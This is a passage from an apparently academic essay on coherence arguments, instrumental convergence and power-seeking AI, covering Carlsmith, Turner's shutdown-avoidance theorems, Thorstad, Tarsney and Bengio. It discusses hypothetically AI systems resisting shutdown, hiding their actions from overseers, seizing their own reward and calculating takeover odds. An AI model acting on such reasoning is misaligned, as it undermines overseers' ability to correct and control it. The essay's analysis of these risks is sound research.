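Gustafsson considers a closely related rule, on which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to deviate, and argues that rationality doesn't require agents to follow it. His reason is that by the fourth offer, the agent has already lost the chance to get the album for free, and a lost opportunity shouldn't affect what it does next. That is a reasonable point about rationality, but a prediction about machines depends on what they will do, and an agent that can protect itself without giving anything up has a good reason to follow the rule.

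### When chance decides the offer

Some commenters objected that the rule fills in the agent's preferences bit by bit as it makes choices, and that an agent facing many possible offers would have to fill them in beforehand. An invented case shows the difficulty. Suppose the agent's gap between the egg and the album is wide enough that even $100 doesn't settle the matter. A coin toss will decide which choice it faces:

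- Heads: the egg, or the album and $100.
- Tails: the album, or the egg and $100.

The agent might take the egg on heads and the album on tails. Its preferences allow both choices, and Thornley's rule doesn't apply because it hasn't turned anything down. But choosing the other option each time would have given it the same even chance of the egg or the album, plus $100 either way.

Thornley replies that chance can also leave an agent with complete preferences worse off than if it had chosen differently. This is true of bad luck, but here the agent could have seen before the toss that another policy was better. To avoid the mistake, it has to choose a whole policy in advance and keep to it. Three policies remain:

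- Take the $100 each time.
- Take the egg each time.
- Take the album each time.

Each of these fits a utility function. For example, an agent that valued the egg at over $100 more than the album would always take the egg. So an agent with gaps can avoid sure losses, but once it settles on a good policy, its choices may look like those of an expected utility maximiser. One commenter said such agents behave roughly as if they picked a utility function at random and then followed it. The coherence argument therefore works better as a prediction about behaviour than as a claim about what the agent really prefers. Bales also suspects that the money pump for completeness works when we only want to model how an AI system behaves.

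### A small price for almost nothing

Bales divides the coherence argument into three premises and rejects all of them. The first, *Exploitability*, is that a money pump supports each axiom. The second, *Avoidance*, is that artificial general intelligence won't be open to money pumps. The third, *Informativeness*, is that knowing a system acts as if it maximised expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

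His objection to exploitability is that nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar. Her preferences violate continuity, because no gamble between two bars and death is exactly as good to her as one bar.

Suppose she has two bars and a one-in-a-million risk of death. She would pay a penny to remove the risk, even if it were one in a billion or one in a trillion. An exploiter can therefore charge her a penny for almost nothing. This isn't a sure loss, though, because she does get rid of a small risk of death. Gustafsson calls the argument "almost a money-pump argument" and still finds it compelling.

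Bales doubts that an AI system would necessarily avoid such payments. One designed to reduce suffering might give infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people, and so pay a fixed price for any reduction in the risk of such suffering. It still wouldn't be easy to exploit, because if a stranger promised it something infinitely valuable for £100, it would have to consider whether he was lying and whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere.

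He suggests that theorists could drop continuity, since formal models of choice exist without it, though these models may predict less. Theorists could also keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, without claiming that avoiding losses requires it.

### Is full protection worth the price?

The argument that AI systems will avoid sure losses relies on pressure from developers, competition and the systems themselves to avoid mistakes that cause losses. This pressure should make such mistakes rarer, but it won't necessarily make the systems immune to every money pump.

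Bales points out that even successful organisations can have cyclic preferences. Suppose three members of a company board rank three plans from best to worst: Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. A majority then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so the board's preferences are cyclic even though no member's are. Companies face strong competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, presumably because the cycles do little harm or because voting has other advantages.

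More intelligent agents may not be better at obeying the axioms either. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer to obeying them than humans do. One possible reason is that a more intelligent agent makes finer distinctions, so it has more preferences to keep consistent.

Immunity to money pumps also has limited benefits. A money pump harms an agent only if someone uses it, and that person must know the agent's preferences and have the right things to trade. Satisfying the axioms doesn't protect an agent against threats, lies or a trader who knows more about the stock market. Teaching the agent about finance might be a better use of effort than removing every inconsistency. Acting exactly as expected utility theory requires can also be computationally intractable.

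Bales also argues that an AI system with cyclic preferences might prefer not to remove the cycle when designing its successor, even if it could. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it has to remove one of these preferences, and the successor might end up preferring A to C. The successor would then pay to get A instead of C, which the original system would regard as paying to make things worse.

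He concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to sure losses plausibly outweigh the benefits. He still accepts the weaker claim that the pressure to avoid losses will bring AI systems closer to maximising expected utility. That claim applies most to situations they meet often and where someone is likely to exploit them, and it seems about as much as the argument can support. A system could still trade consistently with people every day and have confused preferences about everything else.

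### Twitching on purpose

Even an agent that loses money in a cycle may be maximising expected utility. The fruit trader might value a cherry most at the first trade, a banana most at the second and an apple most at the third. It would then have bought what it wanted each time. Bales showed that any behaviour fits some utility function, and rejects informativeness for this reason.

Rohin Shah made the same point in 2018 against the claim that coherent agents must pursue goals in the ordinary sense. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts illustrates it in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* with a creature that only twitches on the ground. If its utility function favours exactly those twitches, it maximises utility perfectly, but nobody would worry about it acquiring power. Shah thinks that there are plausible reasons to expect AI systems to pursue goals, but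 that coherence arguments are not among them.

Grace replies that an argument can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. She adds that coherence depends on what an agent really wants, and not only on what an observer could say it wants. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. The first couple is happy to sit there, while the second is stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple has a reason to resolve the disagreement and will probably drive off eventually. Similarly, if the twitching creature has conflicting preferences and can change them, it has a reason to do so, even though some utility function already fits its twitches.

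She therefore regards coherence as a pressure on agents that have preferences, not as a guarantee. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which she is the main author, lists roughly what it would take for an agent to change itself in response:

- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The likely loss is large enough to be worth its attention.
- The prospect of loss makes it want to be consistent.
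- It is able to alter its own preferences.

Grace expects an agent that removes its inconsistencies to end up wanting roughly what it already wanted. For instance, if it treated a red ball as worth anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones, it would probably settle on twelve rather than start to prefer one exact sequence of trades. Because it would no longer undo its own work, it would pursue its aims more effectively. This is plausible for an agent that already has aims, but she says the pressure to become consistent may be so weak that it often doesn't matter.

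Her answer makes the theory informative again by limiting which utility functions count. Gustafsson also needs a limit, so he treats two outcomes as different only if an agent could rationally care about the difference. He admits that without some such restriction, any series of choices could be rational. An online discussion of what counts as coming closer to a utility maximiser suggests requiring preferences that stay the same over time and don't change with trivial details. These restrictions are sensible for most purposes, but they are assumptions about what agents want, and avoiding sure losses doesn't establish them. For example, a traveller who pays to go to Paris and then pays to come home hasn't fallen for a money pump, because she wanted the trip.

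### What inconsistency cost 494 households

Economists have measured how much money someone could extract from ordinary shoppers. Suppose coffee costs $3 and eggs cost $2, and a shopper buys two coffees and one box of eggs for $8, when one coffee and two boxes of eggs would have cost $7. Next month coffee costs $2 and eggs cost $3, and she buys one coffee and two boxes of eggs for $8, when her earlier basket would have cost $7. Each month she pays $1 more to get the basket she turned down in the other month. If she always prefers having more, no stable utility function fits these choices.

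A trader could have bought each basket in the month when it cost $7 and sold it to her in the month when she paid $8. He would have made $2 from her total spending of $16, or 12.5%. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, call this percentage the money pump index:

MPI = [p · (x − x′) + p′ · (x′ − x)] / (p · x + p′ · x′)

Here x is the basket she bought at prices p, and x′ is the basket she bought at prices p′. In *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024) also argue that the amount a trader could extract from a consumer is a useful measure of how far she departs from maximising utility.

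Echenique and colleagues used checkout records from four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city between 1991 and 1993. They grouped each household's food purchases into 26 four-week periods and looked for inconsistent cycles of up to four periods. Of the 494 households, 396 (80%) had at least one such cycle. But the typical index was only about 6%, or $12.80 for a household that spent the average $213 a month on food. Few households had a typical index above 10%.

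Some of these inconsistencies may not be real. The records give shelf prices, but shoppers who used coupons paid less. When Echenique and colleagues allowed for price errors about as large as the coupon discounts, none of the violations was big enough to rule out consistent preferences. Their test is lenient, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, it rejected consistency in only about 5% of cases.

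Passing such a test doesn't show much either. In simulations where each household divided its spending among products at random, only three or four of the 494 violated the axiom on average. A shopper with no preferences would usually have looked more consistent than the real ones. The study also involves choices between known baskets of food, so it is evidence about whether people have stable utilities but not about how they deal with risk.

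The trader in the study is imaginary, so nobody collected the 6%. This fits Bales's point that an inconsistency may not harm an agent until someone exploits it. AI systems might be more exposed than shoppers because, as he notes, an adversary could obtain a system's source code. A company that lost 6% of its spending because its purchasing system was inconsistent would have a good reason to fix the inconsistency, but only in its purchases.

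## Do arguments that AI will seek power depend on expected utility?

Even if avoiding sure losses doesn't turn AI systems into expected utility maximisers, they could still be dangerous. The best-known worry is that advanced AI systems would try to gain power over people. It rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as money, computers and freedom from interference. Some arguments for that claim assume that the agent maximises expected utility, while others assume only that it pursues its goals competently.

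### Six claims about 2070

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the worry down into six claims about what will happen by 2070. They concern what one could call strategic planners, which are AI systems with three properties:

- They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, business strategy, hacking or persuasion.
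- They make plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world, and carry them out.
- Their models are good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power.

The right-hand column below shows how much each claim requires of the agent.

| Claim | What it requires of the agent |
| --- | --- |
| 1. It will become possible and affordable to build strategic planners. | competent planning |
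| 2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them. | planning that is useful to people |
| 3. Planners that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that sometimes would but still look attractive to use. | goals that power would help with |
| 4. Some planners will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over $1 trillion in total. | acting on the usefulness of power |
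| 5. This will grow until nearly all humans have permanently lost power. | seeking a great deal of power, successfully |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe. | nothing further |

Each claim assumes that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith gave the first a probability of about 65%. He put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 5% in 2021, and at more than 10% a year later.

None of the six claims mentions expected utility, and Carlsmith says he is trying not to rely on it. He doesn't assume that a planner has simple or constant objectives, plans all the time, or is even a single system. For example, a company might automate its chief executive's work with one system that proposes plans, another that predicts their effect on earnings, a third that predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth that splits the plans into tasks. Together these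 systems would be planning for earnings, although no single one would be pursuing them.

Carlsmith counts a system as a planner if people can predict its behaviour by supposing that it plans. This is a much weaker condition than behaving as if it maximises expected utility. Someone who books a trip from New York to San Francisco meets Carlsmith's condition, even if her preferences among Californian cities are circular.

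Some steps in these arguments are still easier to support if the agent maximises expected utility. A maximiser will seek more power whenever the benefits even slightly outweigh the drawbacks and risks. An agent that takes the first good plan it finds may stop well before more power ceases to be useful. Giving up expected utility therefore weakens the inference from "power would help" to "the system will seek it", and weakens even more any conclusion about how much power it will seek.

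Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could be false of some planners. He imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, wrongly sends electricity to only one of two towns. It could plan cleverly to do this without considering whether to hack into more computers or resist the engineers. But it would have to overlook those plans consistently despite understanding that they would work, which he suspects would be hard to arrange.

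One of his examples of AI systems discovering the value of resources is an OpenAI experiment with a simulated game of hide-and-seek. Hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, and then to lock away the ramps that seekers were using to get in. This supports the idea that training can teach agents to control resources without rewarding control itself. It is weaker evidence about systems whose developers are trying to prevent such behaviour, since nobody discouraged the players from taking the ramps.

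### Three rooms and an off switch

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*_R(s) − R(s)]

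Here the reward function R gives each state a reward, and V*_R(s) is the most total reward the agent can collect starting from state s. A reward counts γ times as much for each step it is delayed, where γ is between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts the reward for s because the agent gets it whatever it does next, and the factor at the front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a hallway that leads to three rooms, and once in a room it stays there. Each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. Shutdown has a power of 1/2 because the agent gets the same reward forever, which averages 1/2. The hallway has a power of 3/4 because the agent can pick the best of three rooms, and the highest of three such rewards averages 3/4.

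An agent that cares about the long run will choose whichever of the four lasting states has the highest reward. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states, and shutdown is best in six of them, or one in four. An agent that cares only about its next step would compare shutdown with the hallway, and would shut down half the time. Carlsmith also thinks agents with short-term goals have weaker reasons to seek power, though he expects people to want agents that can pursue long-term goals.

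The general theorem applies when an agent must choose between two separate regions of states, and one contains a copy of the other (the same pattern of states under different names). However rewards are assigned to the states, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the region with more options as favour the one with fewer. Since a shutdown state usually leads nowhere else, Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising their long-run average reward would tend to avoid shutdown.

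They acknowledge this result's limits. It covers only optimal agents in finite environments where the agent can see everything that matters. It counts reward functions without showing that each is equally likely, and developers usually try to choose good ones. They conjecture, but did not prove, that such agents would also gather resources at other agents' expense.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that an agent doesn't have to be optimal to tend to seek power. In the rooms example, any rule that chooses among the four lasting states only by their rewards must choose each state equally often over all 24 arrangements of the rewards, so it chooses shutdown one time in four. This is true of a maximiser, a satisficer that checks the states in random order, and even an agent that always picks the worst state.

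Turner and Tadepalli's own condition is broader. They call a way of making decisions retargetable if, for every setting that leads to one outcome, there are other settings that lead to different outcomes. Suppose a player in the video game Pac-Man can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and values these outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Two of the six possible orders favour dying and four favour staying alive. A player that always ran into a ghost, whatever its settings, would not be retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli expect useful AI systems to be retargetable, because developers want to direct them to many tasks.

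So the theorem doesn't depend on expected utility. But if it applies equally to an agent that always picks the worst option, we can't learn much about competence from it. Its conclusion comes from counting, and is only as well supported as the reasons for counting that way.

### What happens in Dreamland

The philosopher David Thorstad, who defended judging a traveller's method separately from her hotel booking, thinks these reasons are poor. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions of the subject often run together:

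- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Like most people, he hopes to be paid every month, but very few people would like to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe requires the last claim on the list, but he finds that the argument's defenders have mostly supported the claim about usefulness.

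He makes a similar complaint about the theorem of Turner and colleagues. He argues that it shows at most that agents will resist being shut down. Such resistance would matter a great deal if an agent were already trying to take over, but the theorem doesn't show that an agent would try.

In his most inventive objection, he replaces the shutdown state with a large region called Dreamland. Its states are all harmless, such as counting sheep, and the agent can move freely between them but can never leave the region. Suppose Dreamland has 97 states and three rooms remain outside it. If rewards are random, the best of the 100 states is in Dreamland 97 times in 100. By the reasoning that made shutdown unlikely, most agents should now go to Dreamland and stay there.

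Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem have two replies. They can accept the conclusion, which implies that developers can make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sensible agent would see that the 97 states are much alike and value them similarly. But then we can no longer predict what the agent will do from the number of states, and the original argument about shutdown fails too. A similar problem arose for the agent that paid to deliberate, whose chance of choosing well fell when someone listed the worse act twice.

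The second reply seems to me to describe sensible agents correctly, and it suggests a better argument. The computer scientist Stuart Russell remarks that a machine can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. It also can't fetch the coffee if it is in Dreamland. An agent that wants coffee therefore has a reason to avoid both outcomes, however many states anyone lists. But this reason comes from what the agent wants, so the argument no longer works for an agent we know nothing about.

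Thorstad also doubts that rearranging an agent's values reveals how it might have turned out. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would describe a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If he could also blackmail or murder her, many more rearrangements would favour crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. Similarly, training might make some values much more likely than others.

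This is a convincing objection to treating the count as a probability, but how reassuring it is depends on how well training works. Thorstad accepts that AI systems will have somewhat undesirable goals, but a system that slightly overvalued green tea would be no threat to humanity. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or so much weight to something else that it outweighed that harm. He points out that the standard examples of badly learned goals involve very simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests.

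He also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model can recognise a terrible plan, but weak evidence about what a system would do in the middle of a long task. Carlsmith had already argued that the hard part is getting systems to pursue what people want, since a system could fully understand what people want and still pursue something else.

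### Easy to please, hard to please

Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, reaches a more limited positive result. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* explains that he distinguishes between power being useful for the relevant goals and superintelligent agents actually pursuing it. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that such agents may tend to prefer choices that keep their options open. But disempowering humans could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with, and an agent that prefers to keep options open need not try to have as many as possible. Gallow concludes that showing AI systems will seek power in a worrying sense requires further assumptions about what they want.

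*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) is a little more favourable to instrumental convergence. Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility, though he doubts that avoiding sure losses would make them do so. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals with a random utility function, in which every outcome is equally likely to get a high utility. He treats power as the range of lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about.

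If one situation lets an agent bring about every lottery that another does, and others too, the random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the extra possibilities extend the range in every direction, as more money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would accept at least a small risk to get there. Gallow warns that some definitions of power make the claim that power is useful true by definition, and so uninteresting. Tarsney admits that these results are fairly elementary, but thinks they capture some of what people mean when they say that survival, information and resources are useful for most goals.

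Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that in such cases, no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what the random agent is more likely to choose. His example works with three or more outcomes, so suppose there are ten. One act lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another act lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 25%, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

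| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The numbers are expected utilities. The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. No measure of power that ranks one act above the other predicts both choices, so we have to know something about an agent's goals to predict what it will choose.

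The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No maximiser could do better than that, and near-absolute power would be almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence may predict a lot about AI systems with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, but rather little about systems in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and even the most powerful individuals have rivals.

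His definition also allows many agents to be powerful at once. If friends are ordering pizza and each would go along with whatever anyone else suggested, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way.

Tarsney's proofs use expected utility. They assume that extra options can't hurt, because a maximiser can ignore those it doesn't want. But a limited agent has to spend time comparing options, so having more of them might lead it to choose worse. Without the assumption, a tendency to seek power is still plausible, but the proofs no longer establish it.

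### When training rewards finishing the job

The argument that seems most likely to hold without expected utility starts from how people train AI systems. Developers want systems that can complete long tasks, so they reward success. Suppose a task takes 20 days, and each day there is a 10% chance that somebody stops the system. The system will finish about 12% of the time. If some habit reduces the daily chance to 1%, it will finish about 82% of the time. Training that rewards finished tasks will tend to strengthen that habit, whether or not the system has a utility function. The same is true of a habit of acquiring spare money or computing time.

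Carlsmith sketches an argument of this sort that doesn't even use the idea of an agent with objectives. If a system brings about a certain kind of outcome in a wide range of complex circumstances, one might expect it to do so in new circumstances too. If the way to bring about the outcome there is to seek power, one should expect the system to seek power. He thinks the argument is weaker when training has selected against any power-seeking the developers could see. It then depends on whether training removed the tendency altogether or only in the situations the developers checked.

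The habit in the example could also be harmless. A system might avoid interruptions by hiding what it is doing, but it might also avoid them by keeping people informed and doing work they don't want to stop. Rewards for finishing favour hiding over good communication only if hiding works better or the developers fail to notice it.

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith admits that his earlier use of instrumental convergence was too vague. A system with an incentive to seek power will do so only if it prefers this to its best alternative. He lists several conditions for this behaviour. Plans must drive what the system does, and it must consider plans for gaining power and stick to them long enough to carry them out. It must also care about some consequences far enough ahead for the power to be useful.

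He illustrates the remaining condition with an employee who could try to steal about $10 million from her company. She has a 50% chance of success, and would have to spend her life on the run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her present life is worth 60 to her, escaping with the money is worth 90, and failing is worth 0. Having to lie and steal takes 20 off the value of success. Attempting the theft is then worth 0.5 × (90 − 20) = 35, which is less than 60, so she stays in her job. She would steal only if her chance of success were above 60/70, or about 86%.

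This is an expected utility calculation, so the argument uses the theory again, but with weaker assumptions. To predict what the employee will do, we need to assume only that she responds to large differences in her prospects. She doesn't have to obey the axioms in every choice, and she needs only a rough sense of the odds.

The example also shows why it matters how easily an AI system could take over. If it were almost certain to succeed, its dislike of failure would hardly matter. If it also had many ways to succeed, it could probably find one that avoided whatever it objected to doing, so even a slight preference for the result could be enough to motivate an attempt. Carlsmith finds this situation worryingly plausible for a superintelligent system, but he thinks people should try to prevent it and may well succeed. Like Tarsney, he expects instrumental convergence to be most informative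 when near-total power is within reach.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, also locate the danger in systems trained to pursue goals. Part of their case depends on maximisation. They cite a result that a reward maximiser's best strategy, if feasible, is to seize control of its own reward and protect itself from interference. But they also argue that a system trained to imitate people could pick up ordinary human self-preservation and dishonesty, which would be dangerous in something with superhuman abilities. That route to power-seeking doesn't require the system to maximise anything.

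Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. Developers can reduce it by narrowing what a system knows, restricting what it can do, or limiting how far ahead it can plan. The least agentic of the proposed systems, called a Scientist AI, would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing any goals in it. Even that might influence events, as a published forecast can influence an election. Bengio and colleagues suggest having the system make its predictions for an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect.

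If agency comes in degrees, showing that no machine can be a perfect maximiser doesn't settle whether machines are dangerous. A system that plans five years ahead but makes many mistakes could do more harm than a flawless planner that looks only ten minutes ahead.

### What a navigator would still want

Several criticisms of expected utility theory have little effect on this weaker argument. Suchman's navigator from Truk couldn't describe his course or list what might happen on the way, but he would still be better off if he had more fresh water and if nobody could take his boat. A backpacker who can't find the best combination of items can still see that a bigger backpack would help. Gaps in an agent's preferences don't matter much either. Thornley's agent couldn't choose between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, but it would object to losing both.

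Other criticisms do bear on Carlsmith's argument, which requires agents to have strategic awareness. Brooks's robot Herbert would have collected more cans if nobody had ever switched it off, but it had no model that could represent being switched off, so it couldn't have planned to prevent it. An agent that only responds to what is in front of it may be very capable and still lack strategic awareness. This is reassuring only about systems like Herbert, and developers have good commercial reasons to build systems that can plan for next year.

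To gain power over people, an agent would need to know a lot about how they would respond. Some of this is interactive knowledge, which it can get only by trying, and early failures would warn people. This lowers the chance of success in Carlsmith's calculation and makes an attempt less attractive. It is hard to judge how much protection this gives, because a widely used AI system could learn a great deal about people from harmless conversations.

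An agent that depends on the people around it can also lose by disempowering them, just as a company that relies on its suppliers' know-how doesn't usually gain by ruining them. A situated agent therefore has a reason to influence people rather than remove them, at least until it can manage without them. Heylighen denies instrumental convergence altogether, but argues from a different premise, that an agent can't examine every option.

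### Would unstable preferences make AI safer?

Critics sometimes suggest that AI systems won't have the fixed goals that the classic arguments describe. If they are right, some dangers become less likely. A takeover that needs years of patient work will probably fail if the system keeps abandoning the plan, which is why Carlsmith includes sticking to a plan among his conditions. A system whose values change as it learns may also try less hard to protect its current values.

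But a plan that takes an afternoon only requires the agent's preferences to stay stable for that afternoon. Unstable preferences also make it harder to keep a system safe by giving it good reasons to behave. Suppose Carlsmith's employee is content with her job on most days, but each day there is a 1% chance that she cares so little about being caught that she would attempt the theft. The chance that she attempts it within 100 working days is 63%. If an AI system behaved like this and a company ran a thousand independent copies of it, about ten would make the attempt on any given day.

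Testing would also be less informative for a system without stable goals. Someone who knows that a system has a stable goal, even a bad one, can work out which situations would lead it to cause harm and keep it away from them. If its goals vary with the wording of a request or with what happened an hour ago, good behaviour in a thousand tests may not reveal much about the next case. The absence of a stable utility function would reduce the risk from long, coherent schemes but could increase the risk from sudden, unexpected harmful acts, so it isn't in itself reassuring.

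## Does the impossibility of examining every option rule out dangerous AI?

Heylighen's argument is more broadly reassuring than the one from unstable preferences. He argues that an AI system devoted to one fixed goal could never become capable enough to threaten humanity, because no physical machine could examine every way of pursuing that goal. He mainly disputes the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that an agent of any intelligence could in principle pursue any goal, however trivial. Bostrom's best-known example is an imaginary machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into them.

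### From 500 words to the end of the world

Heylighen's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Real choices have far too many possible continuations for any physical agent to examine. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms.
2. An intelligent agent must therefore start from the few continuations that are likely to matter.
3. Built-in values pick these out. Animals get such values from evolution, and language models absorb them from human writing.
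4. So values and intelligence can't be separated, and a machine that cared about only one thing would get lost among the possibilities.
5. Aims such as gaining power or removing every obstacle are especially open-ended, so no machine could compute how to achieve them.
6. It is therefore astronomically unlikely that a machine will achieve such aims for the sake of paperclips and go on to exterminate humanity.

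He uses "values" to mean any systematic preferences, moral or otherwise. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry instead of eating it to find out whether it is poisonous. An animal has many such preferences, which respond to different things and often conflict, and nothing in the animal combines them into a single utility.

He illustrates the fifth step with a paperclip machine that tries to remove every obstacle. It would have to prepare for hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs, nesting birds, meteorites and so on without end. Its precautions would also interfere with one another. Replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but brings rust, and replacing metal with concrete brings concrete rot.

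### The spoon in the teacup

The argument draws on the frame problem, which began as a technical difficulty in programming with logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes a program with two rules, that painting an object changes its colour and that moving it changes its position. If someone paints a box blue and then moves it to the garden, the program can't conclude that the box is still blue, because neither rule states that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. With 100 actions and 100 properties, a programmer might have to add almost 10,000 statements about what doesn't change. Researchers have largely solved this problem by adding a default rule that things stay the same unless there is evidence otherwise.

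Philosophers saw a wider problem in how to pick out what is relevant to a decision without examining everything that might be. Suppose a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard. It has to update its record of where the cup is, and of where any spoon in the cup is, but not its record of the room's temperature. A robot with as much knowledge as a person couldn't check all its beliefs every time it moved an arm, so it should check only the relevant ones. But which ones are relevant depends on its job. If it is making tea, it matters that the robot can now fill the cup, and if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is clear. A programmer could write rules for each context, but the robot would need further rules to recognise the context, and Hubert Dreyfus thought the need for further rules would never end.

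Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls the philosophers' objections only superficially related to the original problem. The wider problem is also clearest for robots that store their beliefs as sentences, which neural networks don't do.

In *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012) argued that finding what is relevant is becoming the criterion for cognition. According to Seager, their first example is general problem solving. The General Problem Solver, an early program, could do logic and chess puzzles, but the number of possible actions soon grew too large for it. Vervaeke and his colleagues hold that relevant things have no property in common, so relevance can't be given a general definition. Instead, an agent has to keep balancing opposed strategies, such as exploring and using what it already knows.

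Heylighen takes one of his figures from their paper. With about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns, a chess player would have to consider some 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe.

### Is finding what matters beyond any algorithm?

Jaeger, Riedl, Vervaeke and colleagues (2024) go further in *Naturalizing relevance realization* and argue that agency isn't computational at all. They describe Vervaeke's own earlier account as still computational. Borrowing Savage's idea of a small world, they argue that an algorithm exists in one because somebody has fixed its symbols and rules. An organism lives in a large world, so it has to turn a vague situation into a definite problem before it can solve anything.

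They give two main reasons why no algorithm could fully capture this ability. First, nobody can list in advance everything that might turn out to be relevant. Second, if an agent treats choosing what to consider as another optimisation problem, that problem needs its own list of things to consider, and so on forever.

In their view, living things escape the problem of having to examine every option because they have goals of their own. A cell makes the enzymes that keep it going, and it dies if the process stops, so some things are good for it and others bad. Even a bacterium swimming towards sugar is picking out what matters to it, without any awareness. A machine, by contrast, has only the goals people give it.

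The example of the bacterium seems to me to weaken the regress argument. A bacterium never has to decide what to consider, because trial and error over many generations has determined what it responds to. Training could do the same for a machine. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that training leaves the machine inside a fixed frame, whereas evolution keeps producing new frames. That difference may be important over millions of years, but it seems less relevant to a plan to defraud a bank, which takes a few weeks.

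Jaeger and colleagues compare their conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. The comparison is apt, but Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent computers from proving hard theorems. They also accept that algorithms can mimic, though never completely, the way organisms find what is relevant. An incomplete imitation may still be good enough to make an AI dangerous.

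Their view also fits badly with Heylighen's, although he cites it in support. He thinks language models have sidestepped the frame problem by learning human values, while they think algorithms never even encounter the problem of relevance. If only living things can find what is relevant, his explanation of why language models work must be wrong. If his explanation is right, a lifeless system can find what is relevant well enough to be very useful, and perhaps well enough to be dangerous. According to *What active inference still can't do*, it is generally accepted that nobody has fully explained how people identify what is relevant, which is a reason to be wary of confident claims about what machines can't do.

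### One goal and a good eye

A huge number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a good one hard to find. A pack of 52 cards can be in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, but a child can sort one in a few minutes. (The theorems about intractable problems avoid this mistake, because they concern the best possible method and not the length of the list.)

Heylighen accepts that no capable agent examines every option. A language model chooses its answer a word or part of a word at a time. Scoring 10,000 words at each of 500 steps takes five million scores, far fewer than the 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of that length. So the first two steps of his argument are sound, and his opponents can accept them. The doubtful step is his claim that a broad set of values has to guide the search, so that an agent with a single goal could not search effectively.

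AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind described in 2017, is a counterexample. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess and had it play against itself. Its neural network looks at a position s and produces two things:

(p, v) = f(s)

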